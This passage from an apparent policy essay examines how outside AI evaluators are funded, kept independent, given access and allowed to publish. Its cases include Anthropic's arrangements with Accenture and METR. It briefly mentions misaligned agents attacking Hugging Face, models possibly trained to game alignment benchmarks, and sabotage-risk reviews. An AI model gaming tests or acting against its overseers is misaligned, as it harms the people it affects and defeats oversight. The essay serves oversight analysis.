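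The PBC form gives less protection than its name suggests. OpenAI became a PBC in October 2025, which made it easier to invest in, as *The OpenAI governance transition* describes. A nonprofit foundation still governs it. A founder who commented on Hobbhahn's essay had seen no sign that early investors in two AI safety start-ups cared about PBC status. That makes the form easy to adopt, but it also suggests that investors don't expect it to constrain them much.

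The detailed rules matter more. Apollo's board had three seats at the time of the change, one of them for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the board grows to six, a second mission director will join. In both cases the other directors have a majority, so the mission directors can object but can't stop a decision without a further rule, such as a veto over a sale.

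Luthien relies mainly on its founders. Their shares carry seven votes each, so if all other shares carry one, the founders keep a majority of votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. This protects Luthien from impatient investors but not from founders who change their minds. Its charter would also let an outside guardian elect a director, but Luthien has postponed the appointment without setting a deadline. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI safety needs startups*, one participant who favours for-profit safety work concedes that such companies have a very bad record of keeping to their principles.

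Nonprofit control has a longer history in assurance than venture capital or the public benefit corporation. A foundation owns DNV and can keep its shares indefinitely, so it doesn't need to find a buyer, though DNV still depends on fees from the companies it assesses. An AI evaluator would struggle to start this way because a foundation that keeps control has little to offer a venture fund.

Hobbhahn suggests that a funder could pay for six months of exploration at organisations that don't yet know whether they have a product. If the research led to a product, the money would convert into shares in a PBC. Otherwise, it would become a donation to a nonprofit. Researchers wouldn't have to choose a legal form before they had customers, although the funder would still have an interest in which one they chose.

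## Whether auditors have reason to report honestly

Shareholders, donors and the company being examined, which usually pays the bill, can all put pressure on an assurance firm. Having the examined company pay, an arrangement called auditee-pays, is normal in financial auditing. Illinois will rely on it from 2028, when large AI developers have to hire their own auditors.

### The argument against auditee-pays

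The usual argument has five steps:

1. The client chooses its auditor.
2. The client can hire somebody else next time.
3. The client prefers a favourable report, because customers, insurers and regulators may read it.
4. The auditor can please the client without lying, for example by testing fewer scenarios or calling a serious weakness "moderate".
5. Lenient auditors therefore win and keep more business, and strict ones lose clients or soften.

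AI developers choose their private evaluators and can drop them, but they don't always want favourable reports. A developer that wants to fix its model has good reason to want harsh findings in private, and OpenAI asked METR to examine whether its own test had contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. But the same developer would usually prefer a mild published conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can turn into "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess. They also warn that the bias may be unconscious, so an auditor need not be dishonest to be affected.

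Bond ratings provide unusually direct evidence that who pays for an assessment affects its result. In 1970, the rating agency Moody's started charging the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's continued to charge investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose to about the same level, and the rise came from bonds where the agency had more to gain from pleasing the issuer. This pattern is hard to explain without the change of payer, though it doesn't prove that the higher ratings were wrong.

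### When reputation keeps auditors honest

Defenders of auditee-pays reply that an auditor sells credibility. If outsiders catch it being lenient, its reports lose their value, other clients leave and injured parties sue. A rough condition for leniency to pay is

p × V > q × L,

where p is the extra chance that a strict report loses the client, V is the profit from keeping the client, q is the chance that outsiders discover the leniency, and L is what the auditor then loses.

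Suppose a client brings in $500,000 of profit a year and would normally stay five more years, so V is $2.5 million. If a strict report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, strictness costs the auditor an expected $1 million. Suppose the auditor would lose all its other clients, each worth the same $2.5 million, if a lenient report were discovered. With fifty other clients, leniency loses money on average once the chance of discovery exceeds 0.8%. With eight, the threshold is 5%, and with one it is 40%.

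Reputation best encourages honest reporting when an auditor has many clients and works in a field where mistakes come to light. The auditor also needs a good reputation among its clients' customers, insurers and regulators. AI developers are unlikely to abandon an auditor for being lenient to a rival unless these groups stop accepting its reports. Insurers that pay claims have the best reason to reject a lenient auditor's reports.

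When clients have more auditors to choose from, reputation can become an even weaker reason to report honestly. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's went up and became worse at predicting defaults as a third agency, Fitch, took business from them. Many proposals for AI assurance aim to increase the number of providers quickly, and this evidence suggests that doing so without other safeguards could make reports less reliable.

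Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, shows that even the risk of a huge loss of reputation may not deter an auditor from misreporting. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, including $27 million for non-audit work. The total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose than to gain. But the Houston office and the partner in charge made the day-to-day decisions, and they depended on Enron much more heavily. Andersen, which had some 85,000 employees, went out of business within a year of Enron's collapse. A rule about client concentration therefore has to cover the people who run the audit as well as the firm.

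### Pressure without fees

An evaluator that charges nothing can still depend on developers. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need developers' cooperation to see future models, so they may avoid findings that could lead developers to withdraw access. In the formula above, V would then be the value of next year's access, which could be most of a research nonprofit's reason to exist.

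Jobs are another source of pressure. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the links between AI companies, charities and twelve evaluation organisations. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would feel if oil companies' investors funded the groups that assessed oil companies. He also quotes the test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published the full details of a conflict.

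The map shows opportunities for influence, but it doesn't show that any evaluator changed a finding. Some of the links are hard to avoid, because people who have worked at a frontier developer are among the few who know how to evaluate one. Still, Bak-Coleman is right that nonprofit status doesn't remove the conflict, because replacing fees with donations mostly means the evaluator might not want to upset its donors, rather than its clients.

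### Anthropic and Accenture

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) lists their work as evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing alignment and testing safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pool or from government, and that it is paying for the work directly because neither source exists yet.

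Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, which can include staff, training, software and computing. The $2 billion in the headline of Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) is the sum of those two investments, not the price of an audit contract. Accenture plans to spend its share, so that money can't be revenue from Anthropic. Some of Anthropic's share may reach Accenture as fees, but the companies have not published a fee, and Anthropic could spend part of the money on its own systems or on other evaluators.

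Accenture would get at most $200 million a year from Anthropic's minimum commitment. That is four times the hypothetical $50 million market for frontier audits in the section on market size, but only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Considering fees alone, Accenture could therefore risk displeasing Anthropic far more easily than a small specialist could.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic is more worrying. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to Stanciuc. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff, to help large companies adopt Claude. Accenture therefore sells services built around the product it will evaluate. If each of those staff brought in $20,000 a year from Claude projects, Accenture would earn $600 million a year, three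 times the highest fee in the calculation above. A damaging report on Claude could put that income at risk even if Anthropic never complained.

Accenture also has a reason to test carefully because it uses Claude heavily and would suffer if Claude damaged its clients' software. But Accenture could protect itself by learning of a fault in private, whereas the public needs Accenture to publish the fault.

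On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, says that these evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer and take no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition. That condition suits the Forum's nonprofit members, which may compete with consultancies for this work, but US securities rules also restrict business relationships between financial auditors and their clients.

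Accenture may still report honestly. Anthropic gives similar access to METR, which takes no fee, so a large gap between the two evaluators' findings on the same model would help readers judge whether Accenture does.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the auditee-pays model comes from pollution control in India. The state of Gujarat requires certain industrial plants to submit yearly environmental audits, and the plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to test an alternative and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

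The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements.
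- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot from chimneys. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did, so auditors had wrongly passed at least 52% of plants. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose them so that the plants would pass.

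The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one. This is perhaps the most useful result for AI, because it means the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

Plants also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a median plant to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of regulatory penalties, made the largest cuts. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors.

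The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show how well any one of them would work alone. It provides little support for central payment without assigned auditors. If a plant could still choose its auditor, the auditor would still want to be chosen, no matter who paid.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many interchangeable auditors, while frontier AI has about six large potential clients in the United States. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier models, many of them in government institutes.

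Random assignment does less to keep auditors honest in such a small market. Suppose four qualified firms share six developers, and each developer is assigned an auditor at random every year. Each firm would return to the same developer about once every four years and would know most of the developer's staff. Random assignment would still help, because a firm could no longer lose next year's contract by being strict. But the firm might hope to sell the developer other services, and its staff might hope for jobs there. Assignment could also send a firm that specialises in biological risks to examine a company's computer security, so auditors would have to be drawn from within each speciality, which may have only two or three firms.

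Repeat measurements can also be used to check some kinds of AI assurance work. A second team can rerun a sample of an evaluator's tests if it has the same model version, tools and computing budget. It can also check whether a safety team approved a release on the date in the auditor's report. But there is no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree widely, which makes leniency much harder to detect.

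Plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator could fine them or shut them down. An honest report on an AI developer may have less effect, because the Illinois fines are small for such companies and the state sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

The Gujarat experiment is a much better guide to the markets for ordinary AI products. New York City's hiring law, for example, covers many employers and requires auditors to calculate simple ratios from data that others could recheck. A city that assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and repeated one in five of their calculations would be following the Gujarat design fairly closely, though it would still have to find the employers that never commissioned an audit.

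### Comparing the remedies

Governments and researchers have proposed many ways to make auditors more independent. The proposals address different weaknesses, and several work less well when there are only about six clients.

| Remedy | What it is meant to prevent | Difficulty in the frontier market |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Clients withholding payment | Clients may still choose the auditor |
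| Assigned auditors | Clients shopping for leniency | Few specialists to assign |
| Limit on revenue from one client | Dependence on that client | Six clients are too few for a firm with no other work |
| Ban on advisory work | Fear of losing larger contracts | Rules out many big consultancies |
| Cooling-off periods | Softer reports in return for a job | Experts are scarce |
| Accreditation | Incompetent auditors | Few agreed methods to test them on |
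| Auditor of auditors | Undetected poor work | Needs scarce experts and access of its own |
| Licensed private verifiers | Lenient verifiers, through the threat of losing a licence | Removing one could leave clients without a verifier |
| Liability | Careless or false reports | Small firms can't pay large damages |

### Who chooses and who pays

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers, starting with the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The fund would give evaluators steadier income than donations do. But evaluators would not be independent if the Forum also decided who received the money, because its members would be choosing their own auditors as a group and might all prefer a lenient one.

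The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, goes further. It proposes a federally overseen clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each job. This comes closest to the Gujarat system, but the fees would be optional, so a developer that expected a harsh report could stay out. Congress could discourage this, for instance by letting federal agencies buy only from companies that take part.

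The amounts needed are small for the industry. A levy of 0.05% on combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $50 million a year, enough to audit ten developers at $5 million each. Brundage and colleagues also mention payment by insurers and large business customers, but they recommend no single model because there is too little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

Until such a fund exists, developers could reduce the pressure by appointing an auditor for several years and giving up the right to cancel without a stated cause. They would still choose the auditor, but couldn't punish it for the first bad report.

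### Limits on other ties

The international ethics code for accountants treats earning more than 15% of a firm's fees from one listed client as a warning sign. The firm must then have an outside accountant review the audit, and after five consecutive years above the limit it generally has to give up the client. An evaluator that earned all its revenue in equal shares from six frontier developers would get 16.7% from each, which is above the limit. To comply, it would need to get at least a tenth of its revenue from other sources.

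In 2002, after Enron, Congress banned auditors from doing most kinds of consulting for their audit clients. A similar ban for AI would stop a firm from designing a developer's safety controls one year and auditing them the next. Accenture would give up more under such a ban than METR would. Large consultancies may therefore have a reason to set up separate evaluation firms, but if they still owned those firms, they would still have an interest in protecting their consulting income.

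The 2002 law also bars an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year after a member of its audit team takes a top finance job there. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so that people who have just left a developer can't immediately audit it either. With so few experts, barring these people only from examining their former employer would waste much less expertise than barring them from the whole field, because they could examine other companies in the meantime.

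Evaluators have started to write their own rules. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page describes as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. AEF-1 requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were among the first to use it.

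Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in AEF-1:

- The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. It doesn't ask about recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.
- A competitor's stake in the evaluator has to be disclosed, but the rule against control applies only to the developer under assessment. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI.
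- No checklist can stop an evaluator from worrying about access to the next model.

The checklist's gap on employment has already mattered. According to Bak-Coleman, one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. He cites METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required, so a less scrupulous evaluator could have complied without revealing the discussions.

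AEF-1 is useful because it gives readers something specific to compare across evaluators and lets developers know in advance what an evaluator will insist on. It is a weak guarantee, since evaluators fill in the checklist themselves. Adding a question about the past four years and any current job talks would take almost no effort.

### Accreditation and the British plan

Recognised bodies already accredit ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, checking that they are competent and impartial. Desai wants AI assessors to be accredited too, but warns that assurance must stay affordable for smaller developers. For frontier audits, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have.

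In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance: accrediting firms, certifying their methods and creating a profession for individuals. It judged the market too young for the first two. Assurance firms offer such different services that a single set of requirements would be hard to write, and certifying a method could imply that experts agree on it when they don't.

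DSIT chose the third route. It planned to convene a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics in its first year, along with a framework of the skills that assurance work requires. Certification or registration of individuals could follow, possibly starting with auditors. The model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards for cyber security professionals.

A profession could help auditors resist pressure from clients, because an auditor who might lose a licence has a personal reason to refuse. But under a voluntary code, auditors don't need a licence to work, so they don't face that risk. The plan also didn't change who chooses and pays the auditor, so it would improve competence more than independence.

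It is unclear whether the government that took office in 2026 will create the profession. Part of the wider plan survives in some form in the National Physical Laboratory's Centre for AI Measurement. A published code of ethics would be the clearest sign that the government has kept the rest.

### Checking the auditors

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for auditors of listed companies, inspect their work and punish failures. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Companies still pay their own auditors, but a compulsory levy funds the board.

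In 2023, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. Inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, after two decades of oversight, the system in which companies pay their own auditors still does not work smoothly.

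Inspection seems to improve audits. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect accounting firms on their territory, which allowed Lamoreaux (2016) to compare those firms with ones the PCAOB could inspect. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* reports that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in the client's controls.

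Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar nonprofit body for frontier AI, with government approval of its standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. The small market would make inspection easier. The PCAOB can review only a sample of thousands of audits, but an inspector of frontier audits could examine all six or ten each year and rerun part of the testing in each. This would raise q, the chance of discovery in the earlier formula, before any disaster occurs. The inspector would need the same access to models and records as the auditor, and AI companies may resist giving it to another organisation.

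Penalties also have to be large enough to matter to the firm. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 for its work at Wirecard, a payments company that had claimed €1.9 billion it could not account for. The fine was trivial for a firm of EY's size, but the regulator also barred EY's German firm from taking on new audits of listed and similar companies for two years, which probably cost it much more.

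*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license private firms, called verifiers, to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from a verifier but could choose which one. Competition would encourage verifiers to develop better and cheaper methods. It would also encourage them to be lenient, because their clients would choose and pay them, so the government would have to measure results and revoke the licences of verifiers that fell short.

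Revoking a licence is hard when there are few replacements. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of giant accounting firms from five to four, and many saw fear of losing another as one reason US prosecutors settled with KPMG in 2005 instead of indicting it. If two verifiers covered six frontier developers, closing one could leave three developers without oversight, and the verifiers would know this.

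Some proposals reward companies for using a verifier. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed giving certified developers a defence against certain lawsuits. This would create strong demand for certificates, especially ones that are easy to get. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A legal defence like SB 813's carries that risk unless someone has already shown that the verifiers are strict.

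### Liability

Making auditors pay for harm caused by dangers they failed to report would raise L, their loss after discovery. Investors can sometimes sue a financial auditor over false accounts, and their losses are fairly easy to measure in dollars. Someone injured in a cyberattack that used an AI model would have a harder time, because they would have to show that a competent audit would have found the danger, that the developer would then have acted, and that the auditor owed them a duty. US courts have long been reluctant to hold careless auditors liable to everyone who might read their reports.

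The size of the firms also limits their liability in practice. An evaluator with 30 employees and $5 million in the bank can't lose more than about $5 million, whether the harm is $10 million or $10 billion. Compulsory insurance would help, and insurers would then want to know how carefully auditors worked. But very high liability could drive careful firms out of the riskiest audits, or lead them to add so many reservations that nobody could rely on their reports.

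Evaluators have asked for protection from lawsuits, which can be compatible with holding them liable for bad work. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter addresses retaliatory lawsuits by developers over unflattering findings. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith work, provided the auditor follows established best practice. A law could block a developer's suit over an honest finding and still let injured outsiders sue over a reckless or false one. Auditors would then face more legal risk from hiding a problem than from reporting it.

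## What outside evaluators may see and publish

Before an assessment starts, the evaluator and the developer have to agree on what the evaluator can look at, whom it can talk to and what it can publish. Legal protection is of little use to an evaluator that can't see a problem or isn't allowed to describe it. METR got unusually good terms for the eleven weeks it spent at Anthropic in 2026, but Anthropic still removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

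### Six kinds of access

| Access | What the evaluator gets | A question it helps to answer | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | The same model and safeguards as any customer | Can a customer get dangerous advice out of it? | Unreleased models, and abilities that the safeguards hide |
| Special model access | Early versions, or versions without safeguards | What could the model do for somebody who got past the safeguards? | How the company trained it |
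| Model internals | Weights, activity inside the network, full reasoning | Does the model's stated reasoning match what happens inside it? | What the company knew and decided |
| Company records | Training data, internal test results, incident reports | Did the company see a warning sign and release the model anyway? | Anything nobody wrote down or handed over |
| Staff interviews | Explanations from the people who did the work | Why did they dismiss a bad result? | What staff don't know or won't say |
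| Employee-like presence | Company tools, systems and a desk | What has nobody thought to send? | Anything the company hides from its own staff |

Developers can grant these in any combination. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and spoke to the researchers who built them, but neither requested nor received access to try those models itself. METR therefore could not test them in ways that any subscriber could test the public models. Readers learn very little from a phrase like "deep access" unless the evaluator lists what it could and could not do.

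Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks access to staff matters most. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. This is a bit too strong now that AI can do much of the reading, as it did in METR's Hugging Face investigation. But somebody still has to explain which documents matter, and only staff can mention an experiment that isn't in the files.

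Evaluators can also learn from seeing a document before and after the company redacts it for the public. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both versions, so METR knew exactly what other readers would not see.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit provides. The level applies to the audit, not the company, so an AAL-2 audit could conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible.

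| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Access needed | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company says | Some non-public information | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold | Yes, and the peak of practice in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says | More non-public information, including about how the company works | How the company handles risk as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
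| AAL-3 | Less again | The full range of relevant systems and processes | The same, with less chance that the company misled the auditor | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Not even that the company is honest | Enough to detect serious deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet |

If a company claims to have trained only one very large model this year, an AAL-1 auditor might accept the claim and test that model. An AAL-2 auditor could read the company's chip allocation records and interview the staff who schedule the chips. But those records could be false, and staff may know about only part of the company. An AAL-4 auditor would need evidence the company could not have forged, such as signed records from every chip, and would have to establish that no other chips existed.

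Brundage and colleagues think neither of the upper two levels is achievable with present technology and organisation, and they want developers, governments and donors to pay for research and pilots. The tools for checking what chips are doing aren't ready, and there are too few auditors to monitor a large company all year. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its review practices would not hold up if a developer tried to game them.

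An audit can also go out of date at any level. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and to withdraw it automatically when a condition fails. For example, a conclusion about a model's safeguards might lapse when the developer changes the model. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with automatic monitoring of things that can change overnight.

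### Why the finished model is too late

Most outside testing happens shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that testing only the final model comes too late.

By that point the developer's staff may have used the model for weeks, and some models are never released. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that the company does not plan to release. An evaluator that waits for releases would never test Model 2, although the model could do damage inside the company or help to build its successor.

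Training can also hide a fault from the final test. Cotra notes that companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but that it's hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the tests. A model that has only learned to pass the test can get the same score as one that has learned to behave well. Someone who saw the training tasks, the rewards and earlier versions of the model would have a much better chance of telling them apart.

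However, this takes much more access and labour. A pre-release test can take three days, whereas somebody watching training has to stay for months and learn how the company works.

### Amodei's embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed placing outside evaluators inside each frontier AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the industry should slow down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of misaligned agents can do. The evaluators are the first step of his plan. The second is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with other governments, including authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

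The evaluators Amodei proposes would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. He cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's most candid reason for wanting outside evaluators, which is that Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

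Krywko reports that the evaluators would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

On October 15 Anthropic announced that the arrangement with METR had begun. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, and that it was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. In the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 春夏冬 (2026) describes a team of six with company hardware and workspace, and says that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Accenture's evaluators are also to work inside the company, under an agreement with more serious conflicts of interest than METR's.

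In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed embedded evaluators as one of five elements of a frontier AI law, along with requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing, limits on AI improving itself, and a slower pace overall.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be regulating itself at all. He agrees with Amodei about the danger of a race, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection applies to the evaluators too, because Anthropic picked the first ones and wrote the rule on redaction. A law could take both decisions away from Anthropic, so the November proposal, if Congress ever passes it, would address his objection better than the September one.

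### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had already started when Amodei's essay appeared. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the investigation. Over eleven weeks, that is roughly 27 person-weeks, or half a year of one specialist's time.

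They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR again accepted no payment, only free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa writes that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

Anthropic announced employee-like access after about nine of the eleven weeks had passed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the lack of unrestricted access to internal systems among the limits of the work. The results therefore show what a small team can learn from records and interviews, but they are a weak test of Amodei's proposal, under which evaluators could look around for themselves.

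### The estimate and its range

METR published its assessment on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

Part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If the index had been gaining 10 points a year, it would now be gaining 19. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis also matter:

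| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, so the acceleration may be smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would be some reason to trust the 1.9 figure.

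METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses how unsure it is. If the current rate is twice the old one, AI would be adding 0.8 of the old rate, compared with 0.24 if it is 1.3 times the old rate and 1.6 if it is 3 times. One researcher told METR that AI had made it worth trying many ideas that used to take too long to set up, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

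Staff felt a much larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls they put it at about 12 times on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The two figures can both be right. Suppose half of a project's time goes on work at a desk and the other half on waiting for training runs. Making the desk work 12 times faster speeds up the project by

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8 times.

The width of the range matters for Amodei's proposed limits. If a law capped progress at 1.5 times the historical rate, Anthropic would be breaking it by METR's main estimate but complying by the estimate that includes all developers' models. Regulators would have to specify the index, the models and the method in advance, or each company would choose the analysis that suited it. Even then, a company could get faster at open-ended research without exceeding the limit, because the benchmarks mostly measure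 tasks with clear answers.

### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's August report covered the period up to July 15. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

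METR had also read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the published version that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

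The public wording turned an uncertain estimate of 1.97 into a statement that the company was below the threshold of 2. That statement was defensible, but nobody outside could have known how close or uncertain the estimate was without seeing the private version. This is the best evidence so far that this kind of access is worth having.

METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence before. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but judged that Anthropic's February report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, and agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests. METR published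 its original review beside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see the company's original errors.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

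Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. This was a wider power than the one in Amodei's essay, perhaps because the work began a month before the essay. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

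This right to point out a gap matters a lot, because otherwise a company could remove the most worrying evidence and leave a report that looked complete. Because of it, readers at least know that the estimate of "about twice" rests partly on things they cannot see. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

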